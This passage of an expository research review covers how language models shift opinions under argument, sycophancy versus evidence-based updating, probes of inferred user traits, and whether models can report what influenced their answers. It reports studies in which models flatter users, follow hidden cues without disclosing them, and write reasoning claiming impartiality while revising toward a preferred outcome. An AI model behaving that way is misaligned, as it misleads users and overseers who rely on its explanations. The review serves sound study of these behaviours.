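Models released in 2026 still change their positions under argument, although the studies showing this differ in design from Geng and colleagues' study. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus tried to argue other models and copies of themselves out of their verdicts. On one set of yes-or-no safety judgements, GPT-5.4 changed 68.7 per cent of other models' verdicts and 49.5 per cent of its own. Claude Opus changed more of its own verdicts (61.5 per cent) than of other models' (45.9 per cent). A debate between two copies of one model may therefore go differently from a debate between two different models.

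Many changes of opinion are moves away from neutrality rather than reversals. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 289 five-turn conversations in which a simulated user argued with the model. The verdict stayed the same in only 31.5 per cent of them. In 44 per cent of the conversations where the user took a side, the model began elsewhere and ended on the user's side. The most common step between two turns was from neutral to agreement, and the second most common was from neutral to disagreement.

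Models' opinions also tend to settle as a conversation goes on. In *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), Gemini and Luna, an OpenAI model, rated their own opinions over 20 rounds. In the last three rounds, 70 to 80 per cent of participants, depending on their role, gave the same rating each time. Two copies of Luna moved closer together, but pairs of different models moved apart, so stable ratings did not necessarily mean agreement. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) likewise found that models without assigned roles settled at their own levels instead of becoming increasingly extreme. Grok 4.1 stayed on the supportive side, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint.

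### Updating on arguments or continuing the text

A model is right to change its opinion if the conversation gave it a good reason to. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 60 per cent, and a source that is right 80 per cent of the time says the answer is B. The odds for A were 1.5 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies them by 0.2/0.8, which gives 0.375 to 1, or a probability of about 27 per cent, so the model should now answer B. If the same source repeats its claim three times in different words, the probability should stay at 27 per cent, because repetition adds no evidence. A model that only continues the text might move further towards B with each repetition, because B becomes more prominent in the transcript.

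Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge an update by the support available at the time rather than by whether the new answer is correct. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions together with a claim that a wrong option was right. The models adopted the wrong option more often as the stated accuracy of the source rose. When a user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user. Whether the user would see the answer made little difference. These results look more like weighing evidence than pleasing the user, although an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

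A model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may resist suggestions in general, even from reliable sources. On a set of questions, half of which the model had first answered incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Sonnet 5 78 per cent. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 98 per cent of the time. Instructions against sycophancy also made models less likely to accept reliable information.

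In open-weight models, Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy, and this also weakened the effect of corrections from reliable sources. Both behaviours therefore seem to depend partly on the same procedure in the weights, which fits the first reading of "internal algorithm". The difficulty is how much influence that procedure gives each claim. *BASIL* (2025) proposes to measure this by comparing how much a model changes its belief with how much Bayes' rule would justify. Most of the models tested made significantly more errors because of sycophancy when they tended to update too much.

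Some of Geng and colleagues' results fit the idea that models change their opinions in response to arguments. In the persuasion experiments, stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds, when the arguments were presumably new. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its opinions when the other model relied on facts, but 15.1 per cent when the other model appealed to respected people who shared its view. The technique mattered less for GPT-5, which changed 72.7 per cent of its opinions in response to facts and 64.4 per cent in response to appeals to respected people.

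The reading experiments fit less well. Geng and colleagues tested Grok 4 with ten survey questions and three conservative political texts. It changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading the full texts, and still changed 90 per cent when they masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. Grok 4 may have taken on the general outlook of the text and answered accordingly, much as models given a few facts about a person fill in the rest of the character. But a text of 80,000 words has perhaps 4,000 sentences, so plenty of argument remained after the masking. Ten of the relevant sentences, without the rest of the text, were also enough to change 76.7 per cent of the answers.

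The model's own words may have contributed too. In the reading task, Geng and colleagues asked for a summary that captured the spirit of the text, so the model answered the final question with both a conservative book and its own conservative summary in the conversation. In a debate, it answered after any concessions it had made. The researchers did not remove or replace the model's replies before asking the question again. If GPT-5 changed its stated opinion just as often when it received only its opponent's arguments, as a document, its own concessions could not be the cause.

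## What a model infers about its user from earlier messages

A user's messages give a model information about the user, which can change later answers even if the messages contain no instructions or arguments. If someone asks about a student loan, then a bus pass, and later asks for a hotel, the model might suggest a cheap one. It could do this based on the user's messages alone, without relying on its own earlier replies. Some researchers look for such inferences in a model's activations, and others compare its answers with and without a user's history.

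### Four traits in a chat model's activations

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They needed conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generate 13,900 conversations. In a typical prompt, they asked for a chat with a male user that reflected his gender.

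Researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is", or the same sentence with another trait, to the end of each conversation. They then trained a separate linear probe for each category, such as "adolescent", on the model's residual stream at the sentence's last token. Each probe multiplies the 5,120 activations there by weights and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds that the user belongs to that category. If there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights 1 and −0.5, the sum would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82.

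These "reading" probes may detect something the model works out only because the added sentence prompts it to guess. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a second set, the "control" probes, at the end of the user's last message, where the model is about to answer. They steered the model with both sets by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the residual stream in ten layers. For each trait, the model answered 30 questions twice, for example once steered towards a female user and once towards a male one. GPT-4 then matched each answer to a user, and random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives percentages.

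| Trait | Reading probe, accuracy | Control probe, accuracy | Steering with reading probe, success | Steering with control probe, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 91 | 80 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 93 | 87 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 95 | 93 | 97 |

Changing the model's representation of a user's trait changed its answers, sometimes for the worse. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

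As in the persona experiments, steering shows that these directions can influence an answer, but it does not show that an ordinary conversation moves the activations far enough along them to do so. The control probes were worse at detecting the traits but better at changing the answers, so the direction that best reveals a trait may not be the one that most affects the answer.

Chen and colleagues then tested the probes on conversations with 19 real people, who asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Accuracy rose during the conversation and reached 78 per cent after six turns, averaged over age, gender and education. Over all turns, accuracy was 70.4 per cent for men and 58.6 per cent for women.

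The 78 per cent average doesn't show that the probes had learned much about the participants. All 19 were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 were women. Assuming nobody was over 64, a program that always guessed "adult, college, female" would have scored $(100+100+58)/3$, or about 86 per cent, without learning anything about any of them.

### What the words alone give away

The wording of the invented conversations is a simpler explanation for the high accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026, not the Garg of the line-fitting experiments) trained a classifier on the same conversations using only short sequences of words and letters, with no language model. It was right 98 per cent of the time for age, 92 for gender, 97 for education and 96 for socioeconomic status. The reading probes were no better within the margin of error, and the control probes scored slightly lower than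 the classifier.

The classifier did about as well without the assistant's replies, so the clues were in the user's messages. Some clues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 88 per cent for age, 76 per cent for gender and 90 per cent for socioeconomic status.

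Chen and colleagues found that their probes generally became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't just detecting the raw text. But if a word count can identify the trait, a probe can succeed wherever the activations retain enough of the wording. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user. A better test would use messages from which a simple classifier can't identify the trait.

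### Miso soup and a stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, came closer to such a test by separating what users say about themselves from what a model might guess. They built 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated users introduced themselves, with or without stating a trait such as race or gender, and then asked for six pieces of advice. The requests mentioned either neutral items, such as bread, or items people associate with a group, such as miso soup.

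The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, which either stated a trait or gave no information about it. A word-count classifier trained on the same text would not learn to connect miso soup with being Asian, so if a probe makes that connection, the connection must come from the language model.

In Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4 per cent of neutral conversations and 98.8 per cent of those with stereotypically Asian items. In Llama, the shares were zero and 24.6 per cent. The Gemma figure calls for some caution because, for most traits, the probe's predictions became more random as neutral conversations went on.

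The answers changed too, although the models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly, "What is my race?" One user, who had mentioned neither a race nor a country, asked for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The model had filled in the rest of a familiar type of person, which looks like task recognition, much as a model can fill in a historical figure from a few biographical facts.

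Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When white users talked about things associated with another race, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped race more often than the stated one. The same happened when non-binary users talked about stereotypically male or female interests. Llama was more reliable, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the wrong gender more often, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

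All these conversations included the models' own replies, so the user's messages may not account for the whole effect. If a model has just recommended three Japanese dishes, its recommendations add to the evidence in the conversation.

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the errors about stated traits by steering the model towards what the user had said. When the user had stated nothing, steering towards "no information" worked less well. For some traits, it made the stereotyped group a less likely completion of sentences such as "I think the race of this user is", but answers to indirect questions generally mentioned that group even more often. The answers therefore depend on more than what the probe detects.

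### A user in 128 numbers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, argue that artificial cues are a poor guide to what models infer from real conversations. They trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. On similar prompts, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights every category equally. On natural text, mostly real chats and adversarial prompts, they scored between 0.39 and 0.43, while probes trained on natural text scored about 0.7.

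The two tests don't quite measure the same thing, however. For natural text, the correct answer was the one the model itself chose in multiple-choice questions about the user. A model that must name the continent of someone who wants help with a spreadsheet will pick one, but its choice may be little more than a default. With no information about a particular user, the three models in the study tended to guess a middle-income European man, without much confidence.

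Holmov and colleagues didn't stop at reading the traits. They took the residual stream at the end of a conversation, $h$, and compressed it into 128 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original length. They then inserted those numbers into a second copy of the same model, which had not seen the conversation:

$$v=A\,h,\qquad h'_{\text{copy}}=h_{\text{copy}}+B\,v.$$

They trained the matrices $A$ and $B$ so that the copy would answer questions about the user's traits as the original did. The copy's only information about the conversation was $v$, and the weights of both models stayed fixed.

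To test whether the model uses this state, they shifted $v$ from one value of a trait to another, for example from male to female, using the average difference between the two groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78 per cent of the answers about that trait to the new value. A shift of the same size in the original activations, calculated the same way, changed 21 per cent, and a random shift changed 13 per cent. Slightly more information about the user could be read from the original activations than from $v$, but shifting them by the average difference had little effect on the answers.

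The traits were not cleanly separate, since changing one also changed the answers about the others 37 per cent of the time on average. In Qwen3-8B, random shifts changed 27 per cent of the answers, and shifts in $v$ changed only about twice as many. But the shifts also affected tasks other than answering questions about the user. They could change a story's main character or a film recommendation, and changing the user's apparent intentions affected how often Llama refused requests.

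This evidence is closer to the second reading of "internal algorithm" than most of the evidence from conversations, because a compact state from one conversation is put into a run without that conversation. To support the full claim, $v$ would also have to reproduce the conversation's effect on a wide range of ordinary requests, and the examples of stories and films are only illustrations. Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices to influence the answers, so the matrices may do this in a way that the model doesn't normally use.

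A model's representation of a user can also differ from the real user. According to *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), editing a written profile of a reader's tastes shifted the model's activations smoothly. But a probe that used the activations to predict whether a user mostly reviewed romance, crime or action was right only 44.9 per cent of the time, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by always guessing romance.

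### Real histories, filler and profiles

Studies of activations rarely show how much a user's history matters in practice. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues asked 38 American students to use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student sent an average of 90 messages in one continuous conversation.

Jain and colleagues then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. Each account ended with a question such as whether the writer had been wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5 per cent of the time.

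Each model answered in four conditions: with no history, after a student's real history, with a short profile that a language model had extracted from that history, and after filler as long as the real history. The filler consisted of unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, with nothing about the student, so it helps separate the effect of knowing about the user from the effect of having a long context. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers with no history and the change in percentage points in the other conditions.

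| Model | No history | Filler | Real history | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +15 | +25 | no significant change |

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, a real history had about the same effect as filler, so the increase in their agreeableness mostly did not come from what they had learned about the student. For Llama, the effect of a real history was 10 points larger than that of filler, but many long contexts made the model produce nonsense, and Jain and colleagues excluded 55 per cent of the filler contexts and 38 per cent of the real ones. Filler also tests more than the effect of length, because it contains many obliging assistant replies, and a model may continue in the same tone.

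Profiles had much larger effects on some models. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sycophantic answers 36 per cent of the time without a history. A real history added 2 percentage points, while a profile added 33. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either.

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer. That instruction alone may have made Gemini and Claude more agreeable, or they may have inferred from the profile what the student wanted to hear. Replacing each student's profile with somebody else's, while keeping the same instruction, would separate the two explanations. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Where they measured how well a model understood the student's personality, that understanding made no significant difference to sycophancy.

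The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. They come from a regression whose estimates strictly apply only to students who are neither men nor liberals, 8 of the 38. Gender and politics did not significantly change the effects, but with so few students, a moderate difference would be easy to miss.

### Political views the model guessed correctly

A second experiment depended more on what the models knew about each student. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation came to their own views. They also rated how accurately the model guessed their politics.

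On average, the conversation history made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched the students' views. But explanations written with the history matched more closely when the model had guessed those views well. Compared with making no guess, a very accurate guess improved the match by about 0.4 points for Claude and a quarter of a point for GPT-4.1 Mini. We would expect this if the models inferred a student's politics and adjusted the explanation to fit.

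A less interesting explanation is that some people give high ratings to everything. They would rate both the guess and the explanations highly, whether or not the history had any effect. Jain and colleagues let the rating of the guess affect only the ratings of explanations written with a history, so their regression does not control for this tendency. Comparing each student's ratings of the two explanations of the same subject would be a better test.

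The students rated the two explanations differently in 48 per cent of the pairs, but some pairs would have differed by chance even without a history.

### One question after two histories

Suppose two users each ask an assistant to plan a weekend in Lisbon. Earlier in the conversation, the first asked how to repair a second-hand bike, how to split the bills in a shared flat and which evening jobs fit around lectures. The second asked about hiring a gardener, choosing a private school and storing wine. The assistant recommends hostels to the first user and an expensive hotel to the second, although neither has mentioned a budget for the trip.

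If the first plan includes a bike tour, the model may simply have carried over the subject of bikes. If the user had asked earlier for everything to be cheap, the hostels would follow from that request. Without such a request, the hostels suggest that the model inferred a trait of the user, and we can test this by changing the first history.

| Change | If only the earlier wording carries over | If the model has inferred that the user has little money |
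|---|---|---|
| The same details describe a character in the user's novel | hostels stay | hostels go |
| Other signs of a small budget replace them, in different words | hostels go | hostels stay |
| The last message asks for a phone instead | no reason for a cheap phone | cheap phone |
| The user adds that they now earn a high salary | hostels stay | hostels go |

As in the earlier tests with edited histories, the assistant's previous replies should be short and neutral, and each version needs many runs.

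Even if all four results suggest that the model inferred a trait, that trait may not be the one in the table. The model could have inferred that the user is young, since young travellers often stay in hostels. A history from a pensioner with a small budget would help show whether the model inferred age or budget. Real results may also fall between the two columns, because a model can use the user's apparent income and still be influenced by words about student life in a novel.

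Whether the inference is welcome depends on what it changes. Hostels are a reasonable first suggestion for someone short of money, and a user who wants a hotel can say so. But a user's income doesn't affect whether there are direct flights to Hawaii, and a user who believes the claim that there were none has no reason to object. Similarly, a model giving advice on a quarrel can adapt its tone to the person asking, but a profile of that person is rarely a reason to decide that they did nothing wrong.

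Some users want stereotyped answers if the stereotype fits them. One man in the study by Chen and colleagues got suggestions for dresses but would have preferred typical men's clothes. A woman got better answers after she set the dashboard to "male", and she was sad that the best setting didn't match who she was.

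## Whether a model can report the pattern it is following

If a user asks an assistant whether it has picked up a pattern from the conversation, it will usually offer an explanation, but the explanation may be wrong. Researchers test these explanations by putting a known pattern or hint into the context, checking that it changes the model's answers, and seeing whether the model mentions it.

### When the right answer is always A

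*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested models such as GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, showing them several worked examples before each new question. The questions came from 13 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems such as judging what caused an event. In one version, the correct option in the worked examples was always A. *BeHonest* (2024), a benchmark that reused this design, kept only the 1,928 test questions whose correct answer was not A, so a model that followed the pattern was always wrong.

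The models reasoned step by step before they answered, so they could have mentioned the pattern. But *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that models of that generation justified their answers after the fact and did not mention what had influenced them. A model might pick A because every earlier answer was A, and then explain at length why A fits the facts.

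Such patterns still affect newer models. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), making the same option correct in all five examples changed models' scores on computer-science exam questions. The effect was largest in small models but persisted in larger ones.

Chua and Evans tested a more visible pattern. In their examples, a black square marked the correct option, and in the final question it marked an option that could be wrong. They counted only cases where the model switched to the marked option. Three reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, named the square as an influence in 17 per cent (Qwen), 25 per cent (DeepSeek) and 35 per cent (Gemini) of these cases. The highest rate among models without such training was 3 per cent.

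### Three sources of a correct report

Suppose the first ten answers in a quiz are all A, and a model answers A to the eleventh question. When the user asks why, the model replies that it followed the earlier answers. It could have produced this reply in three ways.

A model that reports the pattern it is following could have reread the transcript, where anyone can count ten As. It could have used its internal state, if its activations represent the pattern or the pattern's effect on the answer. Or it could have drawn on general knowledge, since its training text probably includes articles about language models that continue patterns.

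A model can produce the reply by rereading the transcript, and another model given the same transcript could have written it. The reply may be correct. But a second model that answered A to the eleventh question without using the pattern would leave an identical transcript, and if it gave the same explanation, it would be wrong about how it reached its answer. The transcript shows that there is a pattern but not whether the pattern changed the answer. The user can check this by rerunning the last question without the earlier ones, as in the test with three histories.

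The network can read the key-value cache when it writes its explanation, so it could draw on its internal state. This doesn't show that it uses the cache for that purpose.

### Applying a rule and stating it

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, compared how well models apply a rule with how well they state it. They labelled strings of five words or digits "True" or "False" according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". After seeing 64 labelled examples in a prompt, the model either labelled a new string or stated the rule. The researchers altered some test strings, for example by misspelling the key word, to check that the model was following the intended rule and not a similar one.

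The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each model's results cover the three kinds of rule it applied best, so the rules may differ between the two models.

| Model | Applying the rule, ordinary strings | Applying it, altered strings | Choosing between two statements of it | Stating it freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99 | 90 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 72 |

Sherburn and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten rules with more than 90 per cent accuracy, even on altered strings. It then could not state the rule in any of 200 tests. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still failed every test for seven of the ten.

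A model can therefore apply a rule that it cannot state. This is less strange if the model labels new items with a lookup like the one Gao and Gao traced, because such a lookup need not store a rule. To state the rule, the model has to work it out separately from the examples.

GPT-4's success is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem. The request to state the rule came with the labelled examples, so GPT-4 could work out the rule from them without knowing anything about how it labels strings. Sherburn and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish introspection from predicting a likely continuation of the text.

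Newer models show a similar gap on harder problems. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested whether models could discover the rules of text games. Models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, but the rank correlation was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), the strongest models reached medal-level scores on puzzles from a linguistics olympiad, but their written rules tended to miss broad patterns that human contestants sometimes caught. Graders would easily have overlooked this if they had checked only the final answers.

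### Cues that change an answer without a mention

Most tests of whether a model discloses what influenced it use a cue that points to a particular answer. When Chua and Evans added a Stanford professor's opinion, the three reasoning models acknowledged its influence in 47 to 68 per cent of the answers it changed. The other models did so in at most 13 per cent.

Models acknowledged cues that resembled ordinary conversation much less often. When Chua and Evans inserted an answer into the assistant's own earlier turn, the reasoning models acknowledged its influence at most 10 per cent of the time. When the user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero in every model. The standard was strict, since a model had to describe the cue's effect and not just repeat the cue. Random variation also changed 1 to 5 per cent of answers, so the cue may not have caused every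 switch.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, using cues that suggested an answer. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the cue in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the answers it changed. The lowest rate for any text cue, 35.5 per cent, was for a claim that the model had chosen the answer in a previous conversation. Young also moved the wrong answer to position A. This changed few answers, but each prompt had only one question, so there was no earlier run of A answers to follow.

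These rates depend heavily on the judge. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9 per cent by one classification method and 97.3 per cent by another. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues 74.8 per cent of the time in Young's experiments but 39 per cent in an earlier study, perhaps because Young's cues were more explicit.

The reasoning also reveals more than the final answer. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Many users read only the final answer. If the developer has removed the reasoning from the history, the model can't reread it when the user asks for an explanation.

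A model may not report its reasoning even when that reasoning is available to it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They added to the model's reasoning a reason to leave out an obvious choice, such as Einstein, and then asked why that choice was missing. The models disclosed the reason in 1 to 18 per cent of cases when it was hatred of humans, and in 14 to 71 per cent when it was more plausible, such as that pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name.

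Some of the higher figures may still be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the question after every run, but DeepSeek-R1 named the obvious choice in 44 per cent of its runs with a plausible reason, so it had left nothing out in those runs. If they count as failures to disclose, the model's overall disclosure rate of 35 per cent could be as high as 63 per cent among the lists that did omit the item.

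Written reasoning can also be misleading. According to *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 often revised its assumptions in a betting task until its estimate fell on the side with the preferred outcome. Yet in its raw reasoning, it almost always stated an intention to be unbiased.

### What a yes or a no is worth

A model that always names the user's suggestion as an influence will never fail to disclose a real one, but its reports will be useless. Zhou, Sang and colleagues therefore counted both missed influences and false reports in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026). They asked each model to end its answer by naming any information the answer depended on, or by writing "none". They also had it answer the question four times without the user's suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion but at most once without it.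 They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or did not follow the suggestion when it was present.

The first two columns of the table give their results for four of the eleven frontier models they tested. The last two are calculated with Bayes' rule for a user who starts out thinking an influence is as likely as not. All figures are percentages.

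| Model | Names an influential suggestion | Names one without influence | Probability of influence if named | Probability if not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 2 | 83 | 48 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17 | 4 | 81 | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 23 | 71 | 37 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71 | 65 | 52 | 45 |

A user has good reason to believe Claude Opus 5.5 when it names the suggestion as an influence, but learns almost nothing when it doesn't. GPT-5 mini discloses the most influences of the four models, but whether it names the suggestion hardly changes the probability that the suggestion affected its answer. In these experiments, suggestions changed only a small share of the frontier models' answers, so a realistic starting probability would be well below one half, as would most of the resulting probabilities.

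Training can improve such reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, with the final line corrected to match the reruns. The average of its accuracy on influential and on non-influential suggestions rose from 49 to 86 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The trained model scored 77 per cent on just the answers that agreed with the suggestion. A model could do quite well overall by naming the suggestion whenever its answer agreed with it, but that rule doesn't help within this group.

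The model may have learned to use information about its own processing, or only to recognise the kinds of question on which it tends to follow suggestions. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that it introspects. The improvement hardly extended to notes in the system prompt, a type of information the training did not include. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, it got better at doing so in the reasoning, but its final answers remained at chance.

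### Describing assistants in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the third source, general knowledge. They measured how often models did things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates for different situations. When the models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did.

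When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation for their self-predictions rose to 0.24. It was higher when Blandfort and Pawar instead used the same models' predictions about capable AI agents in general (0.28) or the other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). The self-predictions therefore seem to contain little information specific to the model. They were also more flattering than the predictions about a generic agent.

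*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similar gap in descriptions of character. People largely agreed with an AI judge about which models were more guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves did not match these ratings. A user who asks "Do you tend to agree with me?" may therefore get an answer that reasonably describes AI assistants in general but not the one they are using. Both studies concern general tendencies, though, and a pattern in one conversation may be easier to report because it is visible in the transcript.

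### Detecting a change in the activations

To rule out rereading, researchers have to change a model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. He told each model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and used activation steering to inject the concept of a word, such as "dust", while it answered.

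An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the injected word, and then identified the thought correctly. A model that had already written the word could have inferred the thought from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the best injection layer and strength. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, although some variants trained to avoid refusals often did. Injections did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

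The results depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20 per cent of trials without an injection and 42 per cent of trials with one. Only 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the assistant's previous reply and asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used information from its earlier activations. This is good evidence that a model has some access to its own state, and that this access can affect what it reports about an earlier turn.

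Other researchers have found similar abilities in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports no false alarms in 30 control trials with a Qwen model and 50 with a Llama model. However, the models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Detection also varies by concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), 258 of 500 concepts had a detection rate below 32 per cent.

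Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model almost always denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection. When given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9 per cent of injections, up from 0.3 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model can therefore deny a change even when information about it is present in the network. Even with the document, the answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a possible 3.2 if all nine were equally common.

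These results do not show that a model can report a pattern it has inferred from messages. An injected concept is a strong, artificial signal in a known place, while an inferred pattern may be much weaker or have no compact representation to detect. A model that detects a state must also determine whether that state changed its answer.

### Asking can change the pattern

A model's explanation also becomes part of the context. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that any self-description left in the context changed later behaviour. In a test of sycophancy, models deferred to the user 0 per cent of the time after describing themselves as independent, and 43 per cent of the time after saying they deferred when uncertain. In new sessions without the self-description, the rate was around 55 per cent, whatever the models had said about themselves earlier.

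If an assistant says that it has been keeping its answers short for a busy user, that statement may itself make its next answers short. It is better to ask for the explanation in a copy of the conversation and treat it as a hypothesis. If the assistant says it inferred from the second message that the user was busy, the user can replace that message and see whether the answers get longer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also use a probe to check whether the model represents the user as busy.
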